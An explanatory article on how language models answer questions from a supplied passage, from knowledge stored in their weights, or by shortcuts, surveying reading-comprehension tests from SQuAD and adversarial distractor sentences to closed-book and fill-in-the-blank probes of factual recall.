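# How language models answer from memory or by shortcut instead of from the text they are given

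## Answering from a text, from memory and by shortcut

Large language models are programs that generate text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People often give a model a document, such as a contract, a medical guideline or a page of search results, and ask a question about it. The model may find the answer in the document, recall a fact it stored during training, or take a shortcut by following a crude pattern that happens to give the right words. The reply can look the same in all three cases. Research on telling them apart grew out of large reading tests for machines. One of the best known, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia.

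### How facts get into the weights

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the first and longest phase of its training, the model goes through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable.

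A language model stores facts in its weights as it learns to predict text, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, it can give "January 1882" a high probability after "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in" only if its weights hold some information about Roosevelt's birth. The example comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which used T5, a model that learned by filling gaps inside sentences rather than by continuing them. This training has much the same effect on stored facts.

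A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears often in its pre-training text. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They made up 2,048 facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed documents about them into the pre-training text. Models that had never seen a fact answered multiple-choice questions about it at the level of chance. Accuracy rose with more exposures, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found a similar pattern for real facts, where accuracy depends on how many pre-training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. A model is therefore likely to have a famous date in its weights but may well lack an obscure one.

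Researchers call what a model has stored in this way its parametric knowledge (the weights are also called parameters), or simply its memory. The word "memory" can mislead, because the weights are not a list of statements to look up. In the English–Arabic model that Gaber and colleagues trained, a training example of a fact in one language helped with questions in the other only 0.9 percent as much as an example in the language of the question. Wording also matters within a single language. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models trained repeatedly on one sentence were worse at applying the fact, or combining it with others, than models trained on varied examples of it. Roberts and colleagues wrote that their model "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way", and pointed out that training does not guarantee that it will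 learn any particular fact.

### Putting a document in front of the model

Ordinary use leaves the weights as they are. What changes from one question to the next is the input. Take an invented passage:

> The Tessel Bridge carries road traffic and a footpath across the river Aune. It opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry.

A user pastes in this passage and asks, "When did the Tessel Bridge open?" The software joins the passage and the question into one sequence of tokens, and the model generates a continuation. The passage is the supplied text, also called the context. It affects the answer only because it is part of the input. Without it, the model would have to answer from the question and its weights alone.

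Roberts and colleagues borrowed names for the two situations from school exams. In closed-book answering the model gets the question alone and has to rely on memory. In open-book answering it can also use a text. Somebody has to find that text, and in many products a search program does so. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this arrangement its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, trained a search component to fetch the few chunks most relevant to a question, and had a language model write the answer with those chunks in view. One version of their system computes

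p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage),

where the sum runs over the fetched passages. Suppose the search step gives one passage about the bridge a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 with the first in view and 0.5 with the second. The total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

The model computes the last factor in the formula with the same weights that hold its parametric knowledge, so it can still draw on memory when the input includes a passage. Lewis and colleagues saw signs of this. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system answered correctly in 11.8 percent of the cases in which no fetched passage contained the answer, though clues in the passages may have helped. Once the system had begun to write the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, it no longer depended on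 any particular passage to finish it. The language model on its own, given only "The Sun", completed the title from memory.

### How tests score an answer

Most of the experiments compare the model's answer with one or more reference answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues used two scores, and both became standard. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it in a form that is easy to work by hand:

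F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

If the reference answer is "1932" and the model writes "opened in 1932", exact match gives 0, while F1 gives 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The test result is the average over all questions.

Neither score reliably measures whether an answer is true. If the reference were "12 May 1932", the answer "12 May 1935" would have the wrong year but still earn an F1 of 0.67, because two of its three words match. Exact match, in turn, can reject correct answers. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that it had marked as wrong. They found that 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing ("April 15" against "April 15th"), 20 were right but missing from the references, and 17 were responses to questions that depended on an unstated time or article. The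 other 93 were plainly wrong. Newer tests often add a second step. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applies exact match first, then uses another language model to judge whether the remaining answers mean the same as the reference. This fixes the phrasing problem, but it can't show how the model arrived at an answer, because the judge evaluates only the answer itself.

### One answer, three routes

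Suppose the Tessel Bridge did open in 1932, and many pages in the pre-training text gave that year. A model can then answer "1932" in three ways. It can read the sentence about the opening, or it can recall the year, ignoring the passage. It can also follow the rule of thumb that a "when" question calls for a date, and take the first date in the passage. The rule works here because the passage contains only one date.

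*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model do well on a task without acquiring all the knowledge the task was meant to require. Models learn shortcuts because training rewards right answers however the model reaches them. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) quotes a test question that can be answered this way, which asks when building activity took place on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building work on palaces and churches in general, then lists two palaces and the church, each with its years in brackets. A careful reader connects the two sentences, but a program can get the same answer, 1688–1692, by looking for a date close to the words "St. Kazimierz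 Church", without using the information that the passage is about building. This shortcut works especially well for dates because a paragraph seldom contains many of them. The simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried on their own test reached an F1 of 72.1 percent when the answer was a date and 31.2 percent when it was a verb phrase, while people scored 93.9 and 82.4.

To pull the routes apart, change the passage:

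> The Tessel Bridge carries road traffic and a footpath across the river Aune. Work on it began in 1928, and it opened in 1935, replacing a ferry.

| Route | Original passage | Edited passage | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the sentence about the opening | 1932 | 1935 | no answer |
| Recalling the fact | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 |
| Taking the first date | 1932 | 1928 | no answer |

With the original passage, a tester cannot tell whether the model read the answer, recalled it or used the shortcut. Removing the passage exposes recall but cannot separate reading from the shortcut, because both need a passage. Only the edited passage produces a different answer for each route, and many experiments in this field are variations on that edit.

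### True, supported, and taken from the text

A user who gets the answer "1932" may want to know whether it is true, whether the passage supports it, and whether it came from the passage. With the edited passage, an answer can meet one of these conditions and fail another. "1932" is true, but the passage contradicts it. The passage supports "1935", which is false. "1928" came from the passage, but it is the wrong date for the opening and the passage doesn't support it either.

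Checking whether an answer is true requires evidence about the world, while checking whether a passage supports it requires only the passage. A model can be good at recalling facts and poor at staying faithful to a passage, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities on separate sets of questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 percent on recall and 36.2 percent on faithfulness to a supplied document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 and 62.1 percent. Newer models have replaced both, but the reversal shows that a ranking on one ability is a poor guide to the other.

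Where an answer came from is harder to find out, because it is a question about cause. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports an answer and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it. They point out that confirming a fact in an outside source does little to explain why the model generated it. The same gap affects the citations that many assistants attach to their answers. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, carried the distinction over to supplied text and proposed a test by removal: delete part of the text and see how far the probability of the original answer falls. They measure the fall as a difference of logarithms,

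log p(answer | full text, question) − log p(answer | text with the part removed, question).

If removing the sentence about the opening lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.01, the difference in natural log probability is about 4.5, and the sentence strongly affected the answer. If the probability drops only to 0.88, the difference is about 0.02.

A small difference shows that the model could answer without the sentence, but not that the sentence played no part. A model with the year in memory may read the passage when it is there and answer from memory only when it is not. Nor does a large difference show that the model read the passage, since a model that simply picks the first date depends on the passage just as much.

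The string "1932" contains none of this information. If the old web pages were wrong and the bridge opened in 1935, the same answer to the same passage would be false.

### When memory is wanted

A model that has a text should not always ignore its memory, because reading depends on background knowledge. In a sample of 192 SQuAD questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues judged that 9.1 percent required knowledge of the world to connect the question with the passage. One question asks which governing bodies have veto power, and the passage names the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union without calling them governing bodies. A text may also lack the answer. For example, Lewis and colleagues noted that Wikipedia alone cannot answer some of the questions they used, and that their system could use knowledge stored in its parameters to give a reasonable reply.

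Familiarity seems to help even when the text contains everything needed. Tighidet and colleagues took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions for each, and replaced the people, places, numbers and dates with invented ones while keeping the structure. All nine models in their study scored lower on the invented versions; Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 95.67 to 92.30 percent. On the questions that called for reasoning, only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the mistakes on the invented versions were the real-world answers, a share that should have been much higher if the models had been reciting from memory. So memory contributes something to reading besides finished answers, though the experiment does not identify what, and the three routes to "1932" are harder to separate in a working model than in a description.

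Supplied text can be wrong. People add it because a model's memory is often incomplete or out of date, as Augenstein (2025) explains in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, but when a document is planted or carelessly written, the model should rely on its memory instead. Models do not reliably do this. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer from their own knowledge and showed them a passage as a distraction. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept its earlier answer in 89.2 percent of cases when the passage agreed with it, in 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and in 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible. Some of the plausible passages may have been right, since the questions had more than one acceptable answer, so these figures measure how easily a text displaces memory rather than how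 often it misleads the model.

Whether a model should answer from the text or from memory depends on the request. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a question that begins "Based on this document" with the same question asked of the model's own knowledge. The correct answers are opposite, even though the conflict between text and memory is the same. According to Augenstein, researchers have barely explored when a text should override memory. If a user asks what year the edited passage gives for the opening of the Tessel Bridge, the model should answer 1935. If the user wants to know when the bridge opened, 1932 is the better answer, preferably with a warning that the passage disagrees.

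## Reading tests passed without reading, 2016 to 2026

SQuAD, a reading test released in 2016, gives a program a paragraph and a question, and the program has to find the words in the paragraph that answer it. It looked like a fair test because a program that could do this for thousands of new questions seemed to have understood what it read. Scores rose fast. In January 2018 a system from Alibaba gave exactly the right words for 82.44 percent of the questions and one from Microsoft for 82.65 percent, compared with 82.304 percent for people. Fortune published the figures in *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), and CNN reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". The fact-checking organization Full Fact (2018) rejected the claim, quoting the test's creator, who considered even elementary school reading exercises harder.

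### One extra sentence

Researchers had reason to doubt such scores before the headlines appeared. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph that resembled the question but did not change the correct answer. For example, one question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

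A program wrote the first draft of each sentence. It first changed the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution. The program then took a stock wrong answer of the right type, here "Central Park", and combined it with the changed question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the right answer. This left up to five candidates for each question, and the main test used the one that made a system's answer worst.

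When Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages for 1,000 questions, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. Choosing the most damaging sentence exaggerates the effect, but the average was still only 46.6 percent with a sentence chosen at random. Human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 percent with the random sentence. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question.

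The errors suggest that the systems were matching words. Jia and Liang found that when one of the four systems they analyzed switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time. The systems did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph word for word, presumably because the true sentence then matched the question at least as well as the false one. A harsher version of the test added ten words without regard for grammar. A search program picked the words, many of them from the question, to mislead a particular system, and the average F1 of the four systems fell to 6.7 percent.

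Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with the added sentences, and its F1 on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4 percent. They then moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used a new set of wrong answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". On this version the retrained system scored 39.2 percent, barely above the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar names.

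### Taking away the question or the passage

A tester can also take information away. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained systems on altered versions of five well-known tests. In the passage-only version, each passage came with a random question, but the correct answer was still the one to the original question. In the question-only version, each question came with a random passage, or with gibberish that contained the possible answers. A system that does well on either version cannot be doing so by combining the question with the passage.

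On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with short computer-generated stories, passage-only systems got more than half of the answers right on 14 tasks. On one of them they reached 86 percent without knowing the question, against 100 percent with it. On another task, a question-only system scored 91 percent and the full system 93. Results on the other tests varied more:

| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
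|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a story and then the next sentence with a word missing. A missing verb is often easy to guess from its own sentence, and the system did slightly better on verbs without the 20 earlier sentences. This was partly because the system was weak. When the missing word was a name, a stronger system scored 74.9 percent with the earlier sentences and 50.6 percent without them. Who-did-What and CNN both use news articles with a missing name. CNN replaces all names with codes so that a system cannot use what it has learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that this accounts for much of the difference between the two tests.

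SQuAD and CNN came out best, and Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD an unusually carefully designed test. Their experiment and the one in which SQuAD systems collapsed a year earlier catch different shortcuts. A system that picks the sentence most similar to the question needs both the question and the passage, so it fails when either is missing, as a real reader would. Only a misleading sentence exposes it. The low question-only score on SQuAD is also partly due to the format. The systems of 2018 answered by selecting words from the passage, so without the passage they couldn't give most answers. A present-day model can write the answer from memory.

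### Why training finds the shortcut first

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat such failures as examples of a general problem: rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world ones. They point to related problems in comparative psychology and education, and suggest that learning systems in general, including biological ones, may be prone to them.

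Training rewards any right answer, which explains how a shortcut can survive but not why a model would learn it in preference to reading. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the reason in how hard each is to learn. They built pairs of questions from SQuAD that differ in whether a shortcut works. One pair asks who "was named the most influential music girl". The wording is odd because the researchers rephrased the questions by machine-translating them into German, Chinese and back into English. In the harder version, the passage says that Forbes Magazine rated Beyoncé as the most powerful female musician and that she released an album with Lisa. With two people to choose from, a system has to recognize that "most influential music girl" and "most powerful female musician" mean the same thing. The easy version leaves out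 the sentence about Lisa, so any system that knows that "who" calls for a person will answer correctly.

Lai and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on either the easy or the hard versions. It reached an F1 of 90 percent on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. They also blocked part of the model's last layer to see how much each task needed. To reach 91 percent, BERT needed 96 units for the easy versions and 384 for the hard ones.

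This difference matters because each training step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the current error. If a simple rule answers most of the questions, the model learns it early, and few errors remain to drive further learning. When Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF, one of the systems that Jia and Liang had fooled, on hard questions only, it scored 69 percent on new hard questions. When easy versions made up 90 percent of the training set, it scored 55 percent. This simple system could therefore learn to match paraphrases, but whether it did depended on the training data. The contrast between the versions is imperfect, since a check by hand found that 6 of 36 hard questions did not require the paraphrase.

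Models learn some shortcuts more easily than others. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, on questions that any of three rules could answer: look in the first sentence, look in the sentence most similar to the question, or take the only phrase of the right type. When tested on questions where only one rule worked, both models did best if that rule was to look in the first sentence. But they also scored higher where one of the other rules worked than where none did, which showed that they had learned a mixture. On multiple-choice tests, the models ended up relying less on the overlap between an option and the passage than on single words that happen to go with right or wrong options, the most informative of which was "and" in RACE, a large collection of English exams.

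The obvious remedy is to add training questions on which the shortcut fails. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of these counterexamples to find the share at which BERT did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. It was 70 percent for the first-sentence rule, 80 percent for the telltale word and 90 percent for overlap with the passage. The rules the models learned most readily were thus the easiest to offset. For matching words with the question and for picking the only phrase of the right type, a gap remained at almost every share they tried. Some of that gap may not come from a shortcut, because a question that repeats the passage's words is easier for a careful reader too.

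In all these experiments, researchers trained small models on one test at a time. A current assistant learns from far more varied text and usually gets no special training for a test, so it has less opportunity to pick up that test's quirks. But it has also learned a great many facts in training, which it can use to answer questions without reading the passage.

### Shortcuts that people can take too

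A model may be able to answer a reading question without the passage because the test is flawed. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) discuss an exam question that begins "Mina's sister's name is" and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader can rule out David without the passage because it is usually a man's name. They trained the language model ELECTRA on only the questions and options of three tests. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent. Without the passages, the model scored 57.3 percent on RACE++, an extended version of RACE, 68.5 on CosmosQA, a test of everyday common sense, and 51.8 on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning at graduate level. With the passages, it scored 85.0, 84.5 and 69.8.

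An average does not tell an exam writer which questions to fix, so Liusie and colleagues propose two measures for single questions. Both start from the entropy of the model's answer, which expresses its uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p(option) × log₂ p(option).

The effective number of options is 2 to the power of H, computed for the model that has no passage. If this model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, H is 2 and the effective number is 4, as it should be for a good reading question. If the model divides its probability equally between two options, H is 1 and the effective number is 2. An effective number close to 1 means that the passage is hardly needed. The other measure is the mutual information between the passage and the answer, which they approximate as

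H(without the passage) − H(with the passage).

A passage adds 2 bits if it takes the model from complete uncertainty among four options to complete certainty, and 0 bits if the model was already certain. A few questions had negative scores because the passage made the model less certain. On these questions, the model was often wrong without the passage, because the passage did not fit general knowledge.

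Three graduate students then answered some of the questions without the passages. They got 91.7 percent right on the 100 questions with the lowest effective number of options and 31.7 percent on the 100 with the highest. Reading the passage raised their accuracy by about 70 percentage points on questions with high mutual information and by less than 25 on those with low mutual information. The model and the students could therefore answer largely the same questions without the passage. If an exam candidate can rule out David without reading, the question is badly written, and it would be odd to fault a model for doing the same.

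Professional exams have this weakness as well. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports scores at four levels of difficulty, from B1 to C2 on the European scale for language learners:

| Level | With the passage | Without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 90.4 | 50.4 |
| B2 | 73.4 | 48.6 |
| C1 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| C2 | 64.1 | 48.7 |

The model's scores without the passage stayed steady as the exams got harder. The paper takes this as evidence that the harder exams are harder because of the reading, as the exam writers intended. At level C1, though, having the passage raised the model's score by only 5.5 points.

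Other shortcuts rely less on common sense. An appendix to *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* reports that models given only the options, without the question or the passage, scored 41.8 percent on RACE++, 57.4 on CosmosQA and 49.0 on ReClor. They had mostly learned patterns in how each test was written, which, unlike general knowledge, don't help on other tests. A model trained on the options of RACE++ scored 21.4 percent on CosmosQA, worse than guessing, while one trained on both questions and options scored 54.0. On ReClor, adding the question raised the score only from 49.0 to 51.8, so nearly all the success without the passage came from patterns in the options. ELECTRA had thousands of examples to learn those patterns from, and a model that has not trained on the test would have less information about them.

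Comparing models with people helps to separate flaws in a test from flaws in a model. People can answer many of the same questions without the passage, which is evidence that the test is flawed. But the sentence about Jeff Dean does not mislead people, so the systems it does mislead have a flaw of their own. This distinction matters little to a user who needs to know what a contract says, because a high score on a test with weak questions is poor evidence that the model will read the contract.

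### Books the model already knows

Tests of long texts often use novels, but famous novels are a poor choice for large models, which may have seen the book and analyses of it during pre-training. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured this problem by running OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the books, on samples of questions from four book tests and on a new test of their own. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between guessing and human performance that the model closed from memory alone, calculated from their figures as (score − chance) / (human score − chance).

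| Test | Chance | GPT-4o without the book | People | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | about 100 | 69% |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0 | 80.2 | 97.0 | 64% |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 64.3 | 51% |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 94.0 | 37% |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 82.0 | 19% |

Models did not always answer better with passages from the book than from memory. On NoCha, where the model judges whether statements about a novel are true, GPT-4o scored 73.8 with 20 retrieved passages and 80.2 with none. On NarrativeQA, the two scores were nearly the same. NoCha used recently published books to try to prevent models from answering from memory, but Yu and colleagues point out that this protection weakens as new models train on newer text.

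Their own solution was to write new questions about existing novels. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 invent events in the lives of supporting characters before the story begins. Four people who knew the books well then judged whether each event was consistent with the novel. In one item, Eustace Scrubb from *The Chronicles of Narnia* is born in London, but in the novel he is born in Cambridge. Most items are less direct, and 88 percent require evidence from several parts of the book. The test has 795 items from 13 novels. Since the invented events were new, no model could have seen the answers during training.

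This design prevents a model from recalling the answer but still lets it draw on its memory of the book. On a subset of 100 items, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 68.7 percent of the time with no text at all, when guessing would give about 50 percent. With 40 passages from the novel, its accuracy dropped to 63.3 percent. Yu and colleagues suspect that stronger models rely more on what they know and tend to ignore the text. A simpler possible explanation is that the passages covered only a small part of each novel and may have missed the relevant scenes. People who knew the books scored 82 percent.

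Because each item has only two possible answers, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. Yu and colleagues therefore read the explanations from the best run of several models. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the book gave a right answer with valid reasoning in 43 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 47 percent. People did so in 79 percent, slightly below their accuracy on answers alone. Checking explanations takes a lot of work, but here it showed a gap between models and people more than twice as large as answers alone did. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well reason better about the books, and they have probably also seen more text about them.

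### How much of the score comes from the text

A score without the text means most when it stands next to scores with it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, runs the same model on the same questions under four conditions. The model gets no evidence, the full text, a few passages that a search program has retrieved from it, or only the passages that contain the evidence. Xia calls the last condition the oracle, since somebody who knows the answer has already found the right passages. The result is a ratio,

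(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no),

where S_no is the score with no evidence, S_oracle the score with the isolated evidence, and S_c the score in the condition of interest, either the full text or the retrieved passages. The numerator is what the text added to the score. The denominator is what the evidence could add if the model did not have to search for it.

Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with the full text and 0.80 with the isolated evidence. Without any text, system A scores 0.10 and system B scores 0.50. The ratio is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.71 for A and (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.33 for B. On an ordinary test they would appear to read equally well, but with the full text A achieved most of the gain it got from the isolated evidence, while B achieved only a third.

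The ratio is undefined when the isolated evidence leaves the score unchanged, because the denominator is then zero, and it is meaningless when the evidence lowers the score, because the denominator is then negative. Xia calculates the ratio for groups of similar questions and averages the results. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Xia had to leave out 9 or 10 of the 38 groups for each of the three main models. All of the omitted groups contained questions that compare two things, which a model can often get right by picking one of the two. In those groups, Google's Gemma3-12B scored 0.775 both with no text and with the evidence. The average ratio therefore describes only the groups in which the evidence helped, and Xia reports the plain scores beside it. A ratio above 1 can arise when the isolated passages leave out a helpful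 sentence nearby, and a ratio below 0 means that the text made the answers worse. Xia sets these values to 1 and 0 before averaging.

Even when it is valid, the ratio measures how scores change when the text changes, not why a model gave a particular answer. Neither a small effect nor a large one establishes whether the model read the text, and the same is true when a single sentence is deleted from a passage. Xia therefore limits the claim to behavior and notes that finding the cause would take other experiments, such as altering the passages or intervening inside the model.

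Xia applied the method to five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. One set of questions was about invented facts, and two came from existing tests based on Wikipedia. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Invented facts | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no evidence | 0.00–0.02 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.19–0.31 |
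| F1, full text | 0.51–0.73 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.47–0.63 |
| F1, isolated evidence | 0.90–1.00 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.73–0.80 |
| Ratio, full text | 0.52–0.76 | 0.72–0.91 | 0.37–0.61 |
| Ratio, retrieved passages | 0.84–1.00 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.22–0.38 |

On the invented facts, the models did well with a few passages but much worse with the full text, mainly because of its length. As the text grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the full-text ratio of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.999 to 0.301, while its ratio with retrieved passages stayed at 1.000. The model could use the evidence but often failed to find it in a long text, so a wrong answer about a long document doesn't prove that the model answered from memory.

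On the two Wikipedia tests the order was reversed, and all five models did better with the full text than with passages picked out by a search. The questions need several facts, and a simple word-matching search that returned only three chunks of text often missed one of them. When Xia repeated the test on three of the models with better search methods and sixteen chunks, the gap narrowed, but the models still did better with the full text. The gap reflects the quality of the search more than the ability of the models.

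The scores with no evidence differ just as much between the tests. They are close to zero for the invented facts, which no model could have learned in training. On HotpotQA, the same five models scored between a third and a half as high with no text as they did with the full text.

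## Answers from memory alone, 2019 to 2026

A program can answer factual questions without a passage by looking up the answers in a knowledge base, a database of statements such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Filling it from text takes a chain of programs, and errors in one spread to the next. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base instead. BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, so it might already hold many of the facts.

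### Filling in the blank

Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA by turning each database statement into a sentence with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". With no passage and no extra training, the model ranked about 21,000 words by how probable each was in the gap. It counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the correct word first. The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from the public database Wikidata and covers 41 relations, such as place of birth and official language.

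The large version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of these facts. A conventional program that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences scored 33.8 percent, even though the researchers gave it sentences that stated the facts and helped it match the names. But always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent. Where each subject has its own answer, as with capital cities, BERT scored 74.5 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the most common answer. On birth dates, from a separate set of facts, BERT scored 1.4 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for always giving the same date.

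BERT's wrong answers were usually of the right type. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first, just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. It may have stored something about Conti, or it may have guessed Italian cities because his name is Italian. Petroni and colleagues thought their test scores understated BERT's knowledge, because a different wording might have drawn out more facts. They also warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to appear together.

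### Closed-book exams

Roberts and colleagues asked the model whole questions instead of having it fill in blanks. They trained T5 further on questions and answers from three collections: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which consist of web searches, and TriviaQA, which consists of quiz questions. They then tested it on other questions from the same collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by model size.

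| Parameters in T5 | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra pre-training | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

In the extra pre-training, T5 filled in names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences. After the same training, a newer version of the largest T5 scored 42.8 percent on WebQuestions, slightly more than the best system that could look things up (42.4 percent). On Natural Questions, the best such system scored 41.5 percent and T5 scored 35.2 percent. These scores are probably too low, because exact-match scoring rejected some right answers and some questions were unanswerable. After adjusting for both, Roberts and colleagues put the model's accuracy on Natural Questions at 57.8 percent.

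They also warned about relying on a model like T5, because it stores its knowledge in a way nobody can inspect, whereas a system that looks things up can usually show what it found. T5 also "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". For example, when asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, which is warmth, T5 gave the answer "confetti", which would sound plausible to someone who has not read Dickens.

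### Guesses that pass for knowledge

Other researchers soon disputed that such scores measured knowledge. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added the word "not" to the LAMA sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest group of Wikidata facts, the large BERT kept the same first choice after the change in 45.0 percent of cases, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did so in 89.4 percent. Negated blanks are an odd test, because many words would make "Birds cannot ___" true and people seldom write such sentences, but "fly" is one of the few words that are clearly wrong.

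In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze took sentences that BERT had completed correctly and put a misleading word in front. Given "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", BERT answered "Kiev" instead of "Moscow". When the added word was one BERT had already ranked high for the blank, its accuracy on 386 birthplaces fell from 100 to 0.5 percent. A random word reduced it only to 88.3 percent. Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT mostly matched the sentence to similar text it had seen. The experiment shows at least that one added word could make BERT get many facts wrong that it had previously completed correctly.

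In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined how much of the score came from the wording of the sentence. In LAMA, the five most common answers for a relation cover 48.0 percent of its facts on average. The researchers built a second test with the same 41 relations in which the answers to each relation occur equally often, so that the top five cover only 7.8 percent. BERT's five most frequent predictions for a relation accounted for 57.9 percent of cases on LAMA and still accounted for 52.2 percent on the new test, while its accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent.

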